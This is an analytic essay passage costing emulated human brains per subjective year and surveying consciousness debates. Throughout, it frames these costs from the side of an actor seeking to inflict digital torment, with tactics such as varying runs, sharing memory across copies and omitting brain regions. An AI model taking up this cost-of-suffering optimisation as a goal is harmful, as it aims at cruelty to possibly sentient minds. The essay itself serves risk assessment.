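An event-driven emulation doesn't update most synapses at any given moment, but it still has to keep them all in fast memory. Any one of them may receive a spike within the next tenth of a millisecond, and a hard drive is too slow to retrieve the data in time.

Plasticity increases the memory required because each synapse must also record its recent activity and changes that are still settling. This raises storage from 16 bytes per synapse to about 32, or roughly 5 petabytes for the brain. Storing many of the values as 16-bit numbers reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes, which would still fill nearly 44,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That is several times more chips than the arithmetic requires, so memory determines how many the emulation needs.

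The analyst's central case uses only 20,000 chips, and the price follows from the cost formula:

cost per subjective year = 20,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ÷ 1 = $350 million

The paper reduces its estimate from 44,000 chips to 20,000 by pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. A large share of synapses are weak, so an emulation might lose many of them without behaving very differently. But the appendix says that nobody has validated pruning for detailed brain simulations. The main text confusingly presents pruning as something that could lower the estimate further, although the 20,000 figure already includes it.

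The table gives the analyst's three cases. The analyst rounded the number of chips down each time, so the last two columns are recalculated by dividing the stated memory by 80 gigabytes.

| Case | Memory | Analyst's chips | Cost per subjective year | Chips, recalculated | Cost, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $175 million | 12,500 | $219 million |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $350 million | 25,000 | $438 million |
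| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $700 million | 43,750 | $767 million |

The rounding makes little difference in an estimate this rough, but pruning makes a large one. The bottom row assumes only established techniques. Even that row may be too low, because some of the values involved in learning may need 32-bit precision. This would raise the memory to about 4.5 petabytes, which would cost nearly $1 billion a year (see the appendix).

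More detailed neurons would also raise the price. If each neuron had 100 compartments and the arithmetic grew in proportion, the neurons alone would need 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would take 46,000 chips and cost about $810 million a year. Event-driven updates would not reduce this cost.

At $350 million, a year of one emulated life costs 20,000 times the $17,500 estimate. A billion dollars would buy less than three years of torment instead of 57,000. The analyst uses a forecast that the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which together could emulate about 2,000 people. The chips would have spare arithmetic capacity, and the analyst thinks they could run a person up to about five times faster than real time. That would lower the price of a subjective year, but it would still be tens of millions of dollars.

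No existing simulation comes close to even these prices. In 2024 Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at about 1/120 of real-time speed. If those GPUs cost $2 an hour, a subjective year would cost about $29 billion. The GPUs may have been cheaper to rent than H100s. The researchers also weren't trying to minimise cost, so better software should reduce this figure considerably.

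### What a stolen copy would need

The short story about the billionaire's son allots a few terabytes per person, which is far too little. Storing one byte for each of the emulation's 90 trillion synapses would take 90 terabytes. Three terabytes would leave about a quarter of a bit per synapse, which isn't enough to record whether a synapse is strong or weak, let alone which neuron it connects to.

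This weakens the argument from theft. A thief could still copy the file cheaply, but running it would be expensive. Storing only one byte per synapse, the story's emulation would fill 1,125 H100s and cost almost $20 million a year. A private owner with one graphics card could not run it in real time. The owner could keep the file on drives and load a small piece at a time, but the emulated person would then live extremely slowly, and the owner would pay for many years of computing to produce one year of suffering.

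### Ways to shrink the bill

Newer chips with more memory than the H100 could lower the cost of an emulation. Some data-center chips carry 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much, so an emulation that needs 2 petabytes would fit on about 7,000 of them instead of 25,000 H100s. Newer chips also cost more to rent, so switching saves money only if the price is below 3.6 times that of an H100, or $7.20 an hour. At $4 an hour, a subjective year would cost about $240 million, which is still more than half of what it would cost on H100s.

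A bigger saving might come from cheaper kinds of memory. The memory in a data-center chip is expensive because it is very fast, but most synapses are idle most of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in mice fire anywhere from less than once in a thousand seconds to fifty or more times a second. An emulation could keep the synapses of quiet neurons in a server's ordinary memory and save the fast memory for busy ones. Data traffic limits this saving, because even at one spike per second the chips move about three times the brain's stored state every second. Even if memory were free, the arithmetic in the central case would still need about 9,000 H100s, at about $160 million a year.

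Other hardware stores data next to the circuits that use it. Intel built one such system, Hala Point, for Sandia National Laboratories. It is event-driven by design and holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 1,300 Hala Points would hold as many synapses as a human brain. Hala Point has no hourly rental price to put in the formula, and its synapses may be simpler than the detailed scenario requires.

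One argument that a faithful emulation will stay expensive is that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. In 2004, the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, performed 41 trillion FLOP/s and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes. Its arithmetic is over 42,000 times faster, but it has only 540 times the memory. If memory is the bottleneck for an emulation, its price will fall only as fast as the price of memory, so a forecast based on FLOP/s per dollar would underestimate what it will cost.

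An actor could also leave out some of the brain's detail. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) suggests that emulation may be easier than people assume, especially if a circuit-level simulation is enough. An actor who wants only suffering can leave out more than a scientist or an employer can. Andregg worries that small errors in the learning rules would change an emulated person as long-term drug use does, leaving them recognisable but with a different personality. A torturer might not care about that change, though it would ruin the emulation as a trusted adviser.

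Even without long-term plasticity, 16-bit storage takes about 10 bytes per synapse, or 1.7 petabytes, and the emulation still needs 21,000 H100s if it isn't pruned. That puts the price at roughly the analyst's central figure, for an emulated person who can't form new memories and whose behaviour may stop making sense after a few minutes.

Demand may not drive the price down either. In the analyst's central case, an emulation costs $40,000 per hour, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker, and the analyst expects AI systems to do the same work far more cheaply than either. Companies would then have little reason to pay to make emulations efficient. Chips would keep improving for other purposes, but the actor might have to pay for much of the specialised software. The first human emulation would also be a very large project, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*,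 a companion essay to the 2025 report, predicts that work at that scale will require an enormous investment.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page overview of the same research, identifies better experimental data as the main need, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Whether anyone can build a working emulation depends on that data, but running one would still take a great deal of memory and arithmetic.

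### Distillation

Distillation could reduce the computation by much more than any of these changes. In AI research, it means training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. An actor could run the full emulation for a while, record what it does, and train a smaller network to do the same. The further reduction may be large, since the analyst's central case, even after all its reductions, needs about a thousand times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. But that gap doesn't guarantee that anyone can compress a particular person to run at 10^15 FLOP/s.

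The cost of distillation depends on what data the small network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, a separate network could learn to reproduce each region's spikes, and a short run of the emulation would provide plenty of training data. If the network can learn only from the person's speech and movements, each simulated hour provides far less. The analyst guesses that reproducing the next few seconds of a person's behaviour would be fairly affordable, but is much less confident about reproducing how their thoughts, memories and beliefs develop over months or years. Learning that might require running the emulation for years of subjective time, at $350 million or more per year.

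A sufficiently rich actor would pay this expense only once. If one subjective year of training data were enough, spreading its cost over a million distilled years would add only $350 to each. Distillation is therefore a stronger objection than better chips to the view that emulation stays expensive, because it could replace a cost for every victim with a single cost.

It is much less clear whether the distilled network would suffer. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, a network that has learned only to behave like the person is a simulation, because it need not produce the behaviour through the same internal causes. It might scream convincingly for the same reason that the diary model writes convincingly. Saad and Bradley's replacement argument doesn't directly support the claim that it would suffer, since the small network may contain nothing that does the job of any particular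 neuron.

Distilling each region separately would preserve more of the original structure, because the regions would still send one another the same signals and only the workings inside each region would change. Someone who thinks digital torment could take little compute could run a version of the replacement argument with whole regions in place of neurons. But each step would then change much more of the brain at once, and the argument depends on small steps.

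## The case that dollars per simulated year do not measure suffering

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that even a full emulation would feel nothing. If they are right, the cost per subjective year is the price of modeling suffering without causing any, whether that is $17,500 or $350 million. Other philosophers accept that an emulation could suffer but question whether a thousand identical runs contain a thousand times the suffering of one, which cheaper computing would not settle.

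### Searle and the simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He uses them to answer questions written in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. But he knows no Chinese, and running the program doesn't teach him any. He concludes that no program is enough, by itself, to produce understanding.

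Searle argues that even copying the activity of a real brain, as an emulation does, is not enough to produce a mental state. He imagines a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's head. A man follows the program by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firing but lack whatever it is in a brain that turns such firing into a mental state.

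Searle argues that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he sees no reason to treat simulated pain differently. He thinks a non-biological machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that finding out which materials have them is an empirical matter. But he denies that running a program could ever supply those powers.

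Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A climate model represents a storm only because people interpret its numbers as pressure and temperature. If consciousness instead consists in the way a system's parts affect one another, then a computer would be conscious if its physical states affected one another in that way and would respond correctly when disturbed. Kanai and Ma call this result conditional. If consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields, a digital simulation may well lack it.

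### Integrated information theory

Searle doesn't identify the causal powers he thinks programs lack. Integrated information theory identifies them and defines a quantity, Φ ("phi"), to measure them. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory, and Christof Koch is one of its best-known advocates.

To find Φ, you take a physical system in its present state and work out how its parts, alone and in combination, constrain what the system's past and future states could be. Then you divide the system at its weakest link and work out how much of this constraint is lost. The greater the loss, the higher Φ is. If nothing is lost, the system is only a collection of separate things and Φ is zero. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

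Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that the cerebellum contributes little or nothing to consciousness, despite having more neurons than the cortex, because its modules work largely independently. They also cite experiments in which researchers sent a magnetic pulse through people's skulls and recorded the brain's electrical response. The response was widespread and varied in waking people, but local or stereotyped in deep sleep or under anesthesia. These results support a link between consciousness and integration in brains. They are weak evidence about computers, because a sleeping brain also functions differently from a waking one, so someone who thinks only function matters would also expect the responses to differ.

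Tononi and Koch apply integrated information theory to a computer that simulates a brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. Simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the machine, and they say that simulating a conscious brain doesn't create consciousness either. To find out what the computer feels, we would have to analyze its transistors. Each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, so Tononi and Koch "suspect" that the machine would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, each existing on the timescale of the computer's clock.

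According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a paper defending the theory, this holds regardless of the software. A data center simulating a year of agony would therefore feel no worse than one running payroll. Kanai and Ma cite a formal argument by Findlay and colleagues (2024) that, by the theory's measure, an ordinary computer can do everything another system does without having the same experience.

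The theory allows for a conscious silicon brain if its physical causal structure closely resembles a natural brain's. An actor who accepted the theory would need to build such a machine, and the rental price of an H100 is almost no guide to what that would cost.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) defends a form of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. His argument about switching between neurons and chips, which Saad and Bradley use, is about whether a silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original, and a companion argument is about whether it would have any experiences at all.

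Suppose that a brain made of chips would have no experience. Then a man's experience must disappear at some point as chips replace his neurons. It could disappear all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience, and Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.

The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees pale pink and feels only the mildest twinge. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this much less plausible than the idea that Joe's experience never faded.

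Searle has suggested that someone in Joe's position might notice the change and be unable to say so, hearing his own voice report a red object while he goes blind. Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's head could hold this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

Unlike Joe's brain, an emulation on GPUs has no separate chip for each neuron. Chalmers extends the argument to cover this. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another, then having each person take over the work of several others, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person does all the work. If the records still affect one another as the neurons did, Chalmers thinks the same reasoning suggests that the whole system has experiences. The setup is close to Searle's room,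 though Searle reached the opposite conclusion. A GPU works in a similar way, going through many neurons in turn and writing their states to memory.

Integrated information theory conflicts with Chalmers's argument mainly at this step. Under the theory, a silicon brain wired like a natural one could be conscious, but when one processor takes over the work of millions of neurons, the physical causal structure changes completely. The theory's supporters are also more willing than Chalmers to accept sudden jumps in consciousness. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibers linking the two halves of a brain gradually weakened, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two.

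Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doubts that introspection is as reliable as Chalmers's fading qualia argument requires. He sees nothing absurd in a person missing a real change in experience if the front of the brain still receives the same input from the back. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers claims that any system with the same fine-grained organization as a conscious brain has the same experiences, not that materials other than neurons can achieve that organization.

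Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes how experience could fade without Joe being wrong about it. He imagines a computer running a conscious program on parts that each give the right output only with some probability, but that by luck make no mistakes. Perfectly reliable parts would produce one full experience, and parts that act purely at random would produce none. Bostrom thinks a sharp cutoff between these would be arbitrary, so there may be intermediate amounts, such as 0.85 of an experience. Joe's headache could likewise throb exactly as it always had while there was less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. Bostrom adds that this undermines only one argument for Chalmers's principle, which might still be true.

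Chalmers never claimed to have a proof. He says opponents can keep their view if they accept its strange consequences, and some do. In Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, a reductionist who sharply disagrees with Chalmers about what consciousness is says the replacement argument works just as well on a reductionist view.

An experiment would not settle the dispute, because a faithful emulation would beg for mercy whether or not it felt anything. The replacement argument still makes suffering more plausible in emulations than in software that merely behaves like a person. A probability near zero or one that emulations suffer seems hard to justify.

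### Whether identical copies add up

Bostrom's account of Joe's headache assumes that two identical brains contain more experience than one. He calls this view Duplication. Under the opposing view, Unification, two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience, and the second only gives it another physical basis. The two views differ on how much experience there is, which is a separate question from whether the brains belong to one person or two.

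The cost formula assumes Duplication, because it counts every run as another subjective year. Shiller notes that counting computations avoids having to decide which cloned or forked systems are separate individuals, but that we still need to know what the resulting number means.

Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. If someone copied a brain in severe pain, the copy would add no pain under Unification, so pain would seem to give us no reason to object to the copying. Bostrom finds this hard to believe, and he strengthens the point by supposing that the universe is infinite, as cosmological evidence suggests it may be. Every possible brain state would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could cause new pain. In a 2008 mailing-list reply, *Re: Bostrom Paper*, one reader dismissed this argument as wishful thinking. The reader has a point,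 because a theory can be true even if it would be terrible for ethics.

Bostrom also has an argument against Unification that doesn't rely on ethics. If Unification is true, whether a pinprick creates any new pain could depend on whether a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in the same state, which would be a very odd way for brains to work.

Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece. You never move during the operation, yet at the end your brain matter is on the other side of the table, so he concludes that you were on both sides from the start. Bostrom replies that two matching streams of experience, one on each side, would explain the case equally well. Duplication seems more plausible to me, though the arguments on both sides rely heavily on intuition.

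The question could matter in practice because an actor pays only once to scan a brain and optimize its software, so the cheapest way to run many lives may be to run the same life repeatedly (Kent 2017, *Replication Ethics*). The table shows what an actor would get under each view, at $17,500 per subjective year.

| What the actor runs | Cost | Years of suffering under Duplication | Years of suffering under Unification |
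|---|---|---|---|
| One year, once | $17,500 | 1 | 1 |
| The same year, a billion times | $17.5 trillion | 1 billion | 1 |
| A billion years that soon diverge | $17.5 trillion | 1 billion | Almost 1 billion |

The actor might try to avoid most of the cost by recording the emulation and playing it back. At one spike per neuron per second and eight bytes per spike, a recording of one minute of brain activity would take about 41 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. Looping that minute for a year would take almost no arithmetic. Under Unification, the loop adds no suffering beyond that of the original minute.

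A recording probably adds nothing under Duplication either. Kanai and Ma say a system runs a computation only if it would also respond correctly to other inputs, and a recording reproduces only the run that happened. Bostrom reaches a similar view by imagining a computer that someone slowly splits into two. He thinks the second mind appears when each half could respond to different inputs on its own, which a recording can't do.

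Some cases are harder to classify. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) describes a second computer that copies each state from the first and then calculates the same state itself, and raises the question of whether reversing these steps changes the answer. These cases matter little to the cost, because an actor who pays for the full calculation every time saves nothing by copying.

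### Small differences between runs

Kent's lives stay identical because the emulations are isolated from the world and all use the same list of random numbers. An actor worried about Unification could make the runs differ by giving each its own list, at practically no cost. If two runs diverged after one second, Unification would merge only that second, out of about 31.5 million in a year.

The difference would have to change the victim's experience, though. If one extra spike changes nothing the person feels, a supporter of Unification who counts experiences would still count one, while a supporter who counts brain states would count two. The actor could avoid this problem by making larger changes, such as to the victims' surroundings or memories, without scanning anyone else.

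Near-copies might cost less than unrelated victims. In the simplest emulation, storing one byte per synapse fills the memory of 2,125 H100s but leaves most of their computing capacity idle. Copies of one person could share the stored synapse strengths if those never changed. At one spike per second, each copy would read 170 terabytes a second, and the chips can supply about 6,400, so at most 37 copies could share them. That would cut the cost per copy from $37 million a year to about $1 million. Copies that learned would soon need storage of their own. In the detailed scenario, only the address of the receiving neuron stays fixed, so sharing would save at most a quarter of the memory.

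On a graded view, nearly identical experiences together count for more than one experience but less than their full number. Someone who holds this view would apply the largest discount to the victims who cost the least to simulate. I don't know of a principled way to set the size of the discount.

### Putting a probability on the premise

Someone who is unsure whether emulations suffer can include that doubt in the calculation:

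cost per expected year of suffering = cost per subjective year ÷ probability that the emulation suffers

If the probability that the simulations suffer is 10%, the $17,500 estimate rises to $175,000 and the $350 million estimate to $3.5 billion. This tenfold increase is small next to the 20,000-fold gap between the two estimates, which comes from disagreement about hardware. The probability would have to be 0.005% to make as much difference. Doubt about Duplication matters even less. An actor who ran only identical simulations and gave Unification a 50% chance of being true would expect about half as much suffering for the same money, and varying the runs would avoid most of that loss.

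The cheaper emulation may be less likely to suffer than the detailed one, because it leaves out more of the brain. If the chances were 1% and 10%, an expected year of suffering would cost $1.75 million with the cheaper emulation and $3.5 billion with the detailed one, so the cheaper one would still cost 2,000 times less.

Dividing the cost by the probability that emulations suffer can mislead, however. If they all run the same kind of software on the same kind of hardware, then probably either all of them suffer or none do, so a 10% probability doesn't mean that one in ten suffers. An actor who runs just enough simulated years to match the suffering of history, if emulations suffer at all, has a 10% chance of having matched it. Running ten times as many years raises the expected total to the historical level, but the chance of having reached that level is still 10%.

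This method also seems unfair to someone who rejects the premise. Searle thinks that no program could be sufficient for a mind, so he might put the probability at zero, and dividing by zero gives no price. It seems reasonable to reply that nobody should be so certain about consciousness, but the 10% is then our estimate rather than his. Tononi and Koch leave more room for doubt, since they only "suspect" that a computer would break up into tiny systems.

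A more general worry is that a small probability multiplied by an enormous amount of suffering can outweigh everything else. Kent observes that few people are strict utilitarians. Most would agree that two deaths are roughly twice as bad as one, but many stop trusting this kind of arithmetic in extreme cases and can't say exactly where those cases begin.

The worry has less force here than usual, because money limits the amount of suffering. At the lower cost estimate, a billion dollars buys 57,000 subjective years. If the probability that emulations suffer is one in a million, those years contain about three weeks of expected suffering, which would not outweigh much. This defense fails if a simulated mind could suffer with unlimited intensity, since no budget would then cap the total.

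A conditional figure, such as "if emulations suffer, a year of their suffering costs this much," is fairer to someone who rejects the premise that they suffer. Searle could accept that statement without changing his position, and he could still check the hardware estimate.

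## How much of the brain must be simulated for suffering to occur

How detailed the simulation must be is the least certain input to the cost formula. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which a computer might model a brain.

The table gives their figures for arithmetic and memory. The last column adds the price of the arithmetic alone, at $2 an hour for every 10^15 FLOP/s.

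| Level | What it computes | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as one module, linked to the others | No estimate | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | $17,500 |
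| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes of single neurons and the changing state of synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 | $17.5 million |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | $175 billion |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of chemical messengers and metabolites in each compartment | 10^25 | 10^6 | $175 trillion |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10^26 | 10^7 | $1.75 quadrillion |
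| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins join together | 10^27 | 10^8 | $17.5 quadrillion |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins sit inside the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 | $17.5 quintillion |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and random motion of every molecule | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 | $1.75 × 10^32 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

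From level 4 on, each level includes all the detail of the previous level and adds more. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so at present prices nobody could pay for one subjective year at level 6 or any finer level.

The level 4 figure of 10^18 FLOPs per second should be 10^19, because its inputs are 10^15 connections, 10 FLOPs per connection per step and 1,000 steps per second. At 10^19, the arithmetic would cost $175 million a year. The memory would cost more, because holding 8,000 terabytes would take 100,000 H100s, at $1.75 billion a year. From level 5 on, the arithmetic costs more than the memory.

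A level 3 simulation needs 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate only by coincidence. Carlsmith counts individual synapses, while level 3 averages about a thousand neurons at a time. Because the simulation contains no individual neurons, the argument about replacing neurons one by one gives little reason to think that it suffers.

Compute estimates for level 5 also vary widely. The detailed scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues is at this level because it tracks membrane currents, but it needs about 10^19 FLOP/s, 1/700 of the roadmap's figure. Most of the difference comes from how many compartments each model uses per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues use five, or about 430 billion for a human brain, while Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 for the whole brain, or one for every synapse.

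### Where detail stops mattering

Emulating a brain is possible only if detail below some level can be ignored. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. For example, a simulation can reproduce what a computer program does by tracking the bits and ignoring the electric currents that carry them, because small changes in the currents don't change the bits. Turbulent water has no such level, since small eddies keep altering large ones. If the brain were like turbulent water, a model would have to track its smallest parts, and emulation would be infeasible.

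Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off lies. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants favoured a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, though most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5. The neuroscientist John Fiala, who proposed the original list of levels, thought capturing what distinguishes one brain from another required at least level 4, and a full account of ion channels and protein changes probably required level 6 or finer.

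Simulating a brain at levels 4 to 6 would cost between $17.5 million and $175 trillion per subjective year, a ten-million-fold range. The poll is also weak evidence because it is nearly twenty years old and the thirteen participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank include an economist and several philosophers.

The participants were considering how to reproduce a brain's abilities and behaviour, and simulating suffering might take less detail than that, or more. The roadmap has separate success criteria for an emulation that shows basic activity such as wakefulness, one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and one that resembles a particular person. An actor who only wants suffering doesn't need the emulation to resemble a particular person, and may not need it to learn. But Sandberg and Bostrom set aside another criterion, the production of subjective experience, and say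 it isn't obvious how it relates to the rest. If some chemical process affects how pain feels while barely changing behaviour, a model without that process could behave correctly and still lack what makes pain bad.

### Simulations at the scale of a human brain

Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024) describes one that ran on 14,000 GPUs. It had 47.8 trillion synapses and used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which place it at level 4. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The earlier estimate of about $29 billion per subjective year uses the 119-second figure.

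That price is an upper estimate of what the simulation would cost today. Neurons in the cortex usually fire far less often than 30 times a second, and at 7 spikes a second the price falls to $16 billion. The GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, a fifth of an H100's, and memory determined how many neurons fit on each one. About 2,800 H100s have the same total memory. If they matched the original GPUs' speed at 7 spikes a second, which nobody has tested, a subjective year would cost $3.2 billion.

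Simulating a whole brain could cost more than $29 billion. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the work, Wang and Aimone (2024) point out that the simulation includes roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses. They assume a brain has 10^15 synapses; with the 170 trillion in the detailed scenario, the share would be 28%. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times the hardware, which would raise the price to about $260 billion if the simulation ran no slower. Wang and Aimone also speculate that if learning and the branches of neurons were added, the neurons could eventually need more computing than the synapses.

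Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI scans of one co-author. These scans measure changes in blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity. At rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the researchers had tuned the model to those same signals, so the correlation shows that they could fit the data, not that the model would predict anything new. They did the tuning on a network of only 200 million neurons and used the results to set up the large one.

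In a second, more informative test, the same person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant each one felt. The researchers fed signals from the visual cortex into the model and let activity spread to the rest of the simulated brain. The average correlation with the real scans fell to 0.53. It was 0.98 in the region that received the signals, but 0.37 in the structures beneath the cortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. A statistical model trained on the person's real scans predicted the pleasantness ratings from the simulated activity with a correlation of 0.575 over 30 pictures. The simulation therefore preserved some activity related to pleasantness, but this does not show that it experienced anything as pleasant.

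A 2025 simulation covers a smaller brain in much more detail. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, researchers in Seattle and Japan used databases of real cell types and connections to simulate a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds. The model has crude sensory input and lacks plasticity and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that adjust the activity of groups of neurons. Arkhipov stressed that running such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

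The mouse simulation allows a check on the roadmap's level 5. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, give its estimated speed as 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, and with nine million neurons,

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ÷ 9 million ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per neuron per simulated second

For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or $39 billion per subjective year. This is about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure in the roadmap, which is close for estimates made 17 years apart. The 2.2 × 10^21 estimate could be too high or too low, because human cortical neurons are larger than a mouse's but most neurons elsewhere in the human brain are tiny.

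Feng and colleagues ran a human-scale network in 2026, with 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and wiring based on brain scans. They used 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their main results are about computing performance. The simulation kept 91% of its efficiency as the model and the machine grew together, and it sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

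That speed is only about 1% of those nodes' theoretical maximum, and the mouse simulation used under 2% of Fugaku's benchmark speed. Much of the loss comes from communication. Feng and colleagues report that the average message between processes was 357 bytes, while the links between nodes work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. The prices in the first table assume chips run at full speed. If an emulation at level 4 ran at 1% to 2% of full speed, the arithmetic would cost roughly $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year instead of $17.5 million.

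### Why none of these is a person

These simulations lack two things that an emulation needs. The first is a readout of which neurons in a particular brain connect to which, and how strongly. The second is knowledge of the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the online analysis that estimated 20,000 chips for an emulation, calls these scanning and functionalization.

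The MRI scans behind the 2024 simulation divide the brain into about 24,000 blocks, averaging 3.6 million neurons each. The scans estimate how strongly blocks connect, but they can't show individual synapses, so Lu and colleagues drew connections and their strengths from statistical distributions. The simulation therefore approximates the subject's brain in aggregate but doesn't reproduce its individual connections. If the subject's memories are stored in particular synapses, the simulation doesn't contain them. It also omits learning and signal delays between neurons.

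Feng and colleagues use random wiring to save memory. Their software can regenerate each synapse when needed instead of storing it, since a computer that starts from the same number always produces the same "random" sequence. This could remove much of the need for memory, the largest hardware requirement of a detailed emulation. But it works only for wiring that a short rule can generate, and nobody has such a rule for wiring shaped by a lifetime of experience. An emulation that saved memory this way would therefore not preserve a particular person.

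An actor who doesn't care who suffers might accept that. But it is unclear whether randomly wired neurons would experience anything, because even a newborn's brain is far from randomly wired. These simulations show that computers can handle a network as large as a brain, but they don't show how much compute it would take for one to suffer.

### Leaving out the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is the easiest large part to leave out. It contains about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the 2024 simulation, and Tononi and Koch think it contributes little or nothing to consciousness. Cases of people born without a cerebellum support this view. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman whose cerebellum had never formed. She had learned to walk and talk late, and her gait was unsteady, but she was married and had a daughter. She had gone to hospital because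 of dizziness and nausea, so she could evidently feel unwell.

Leaving out the cerebellum removes 80% of the neurons but reduces the cost by much less. The cost of a memory-bound emulation depends on the number of synapses, and Lu and colleagues gave each neuron in the cerebellum an average of 100 inputs, compared with 1,000 elsewhere. The next table applies their proportions to the $350 million estimate from the detailed scenario. Their averages give only 24 trillion synapses, half their stated total, so the table assumes that the other half follows the same proportions.

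| What the actor simulates | Neurons | Share of synapses | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 100% | $350 million |
| Everything except the cerebellum | 17 billion | 71% | $249 million |
| Brainstem and structures beneath the cortex | 0.69 billion | 2.9% | $10 million |
| Brainstem only | 0.05 billion | 0.2% | $730,000 |

Leaving out the cerebellum could reduce the compute by even less. Nearly all of its neurons are granule cells, which receive only about four inputs each, so an average of 100 inputs per neuron probably overstates its share of the brain's synapses.

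Leaving out the cerebellum saves more if neurons, rather than synapses, determine how many chips are needed. With 100 compartments per neuron, the whole brain's neurons would need 46,000 chips. Without the cerebellum, the neurons would need only about 9,000, but the remaining synapses would still fill 14,000, so the price would fall from $810 million to about $250 million. This overstates the saving, because the cerebellum's granule cells have so few branches that they would not need 100 compartments each.

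### Regions tied to the unpleasantness of pain

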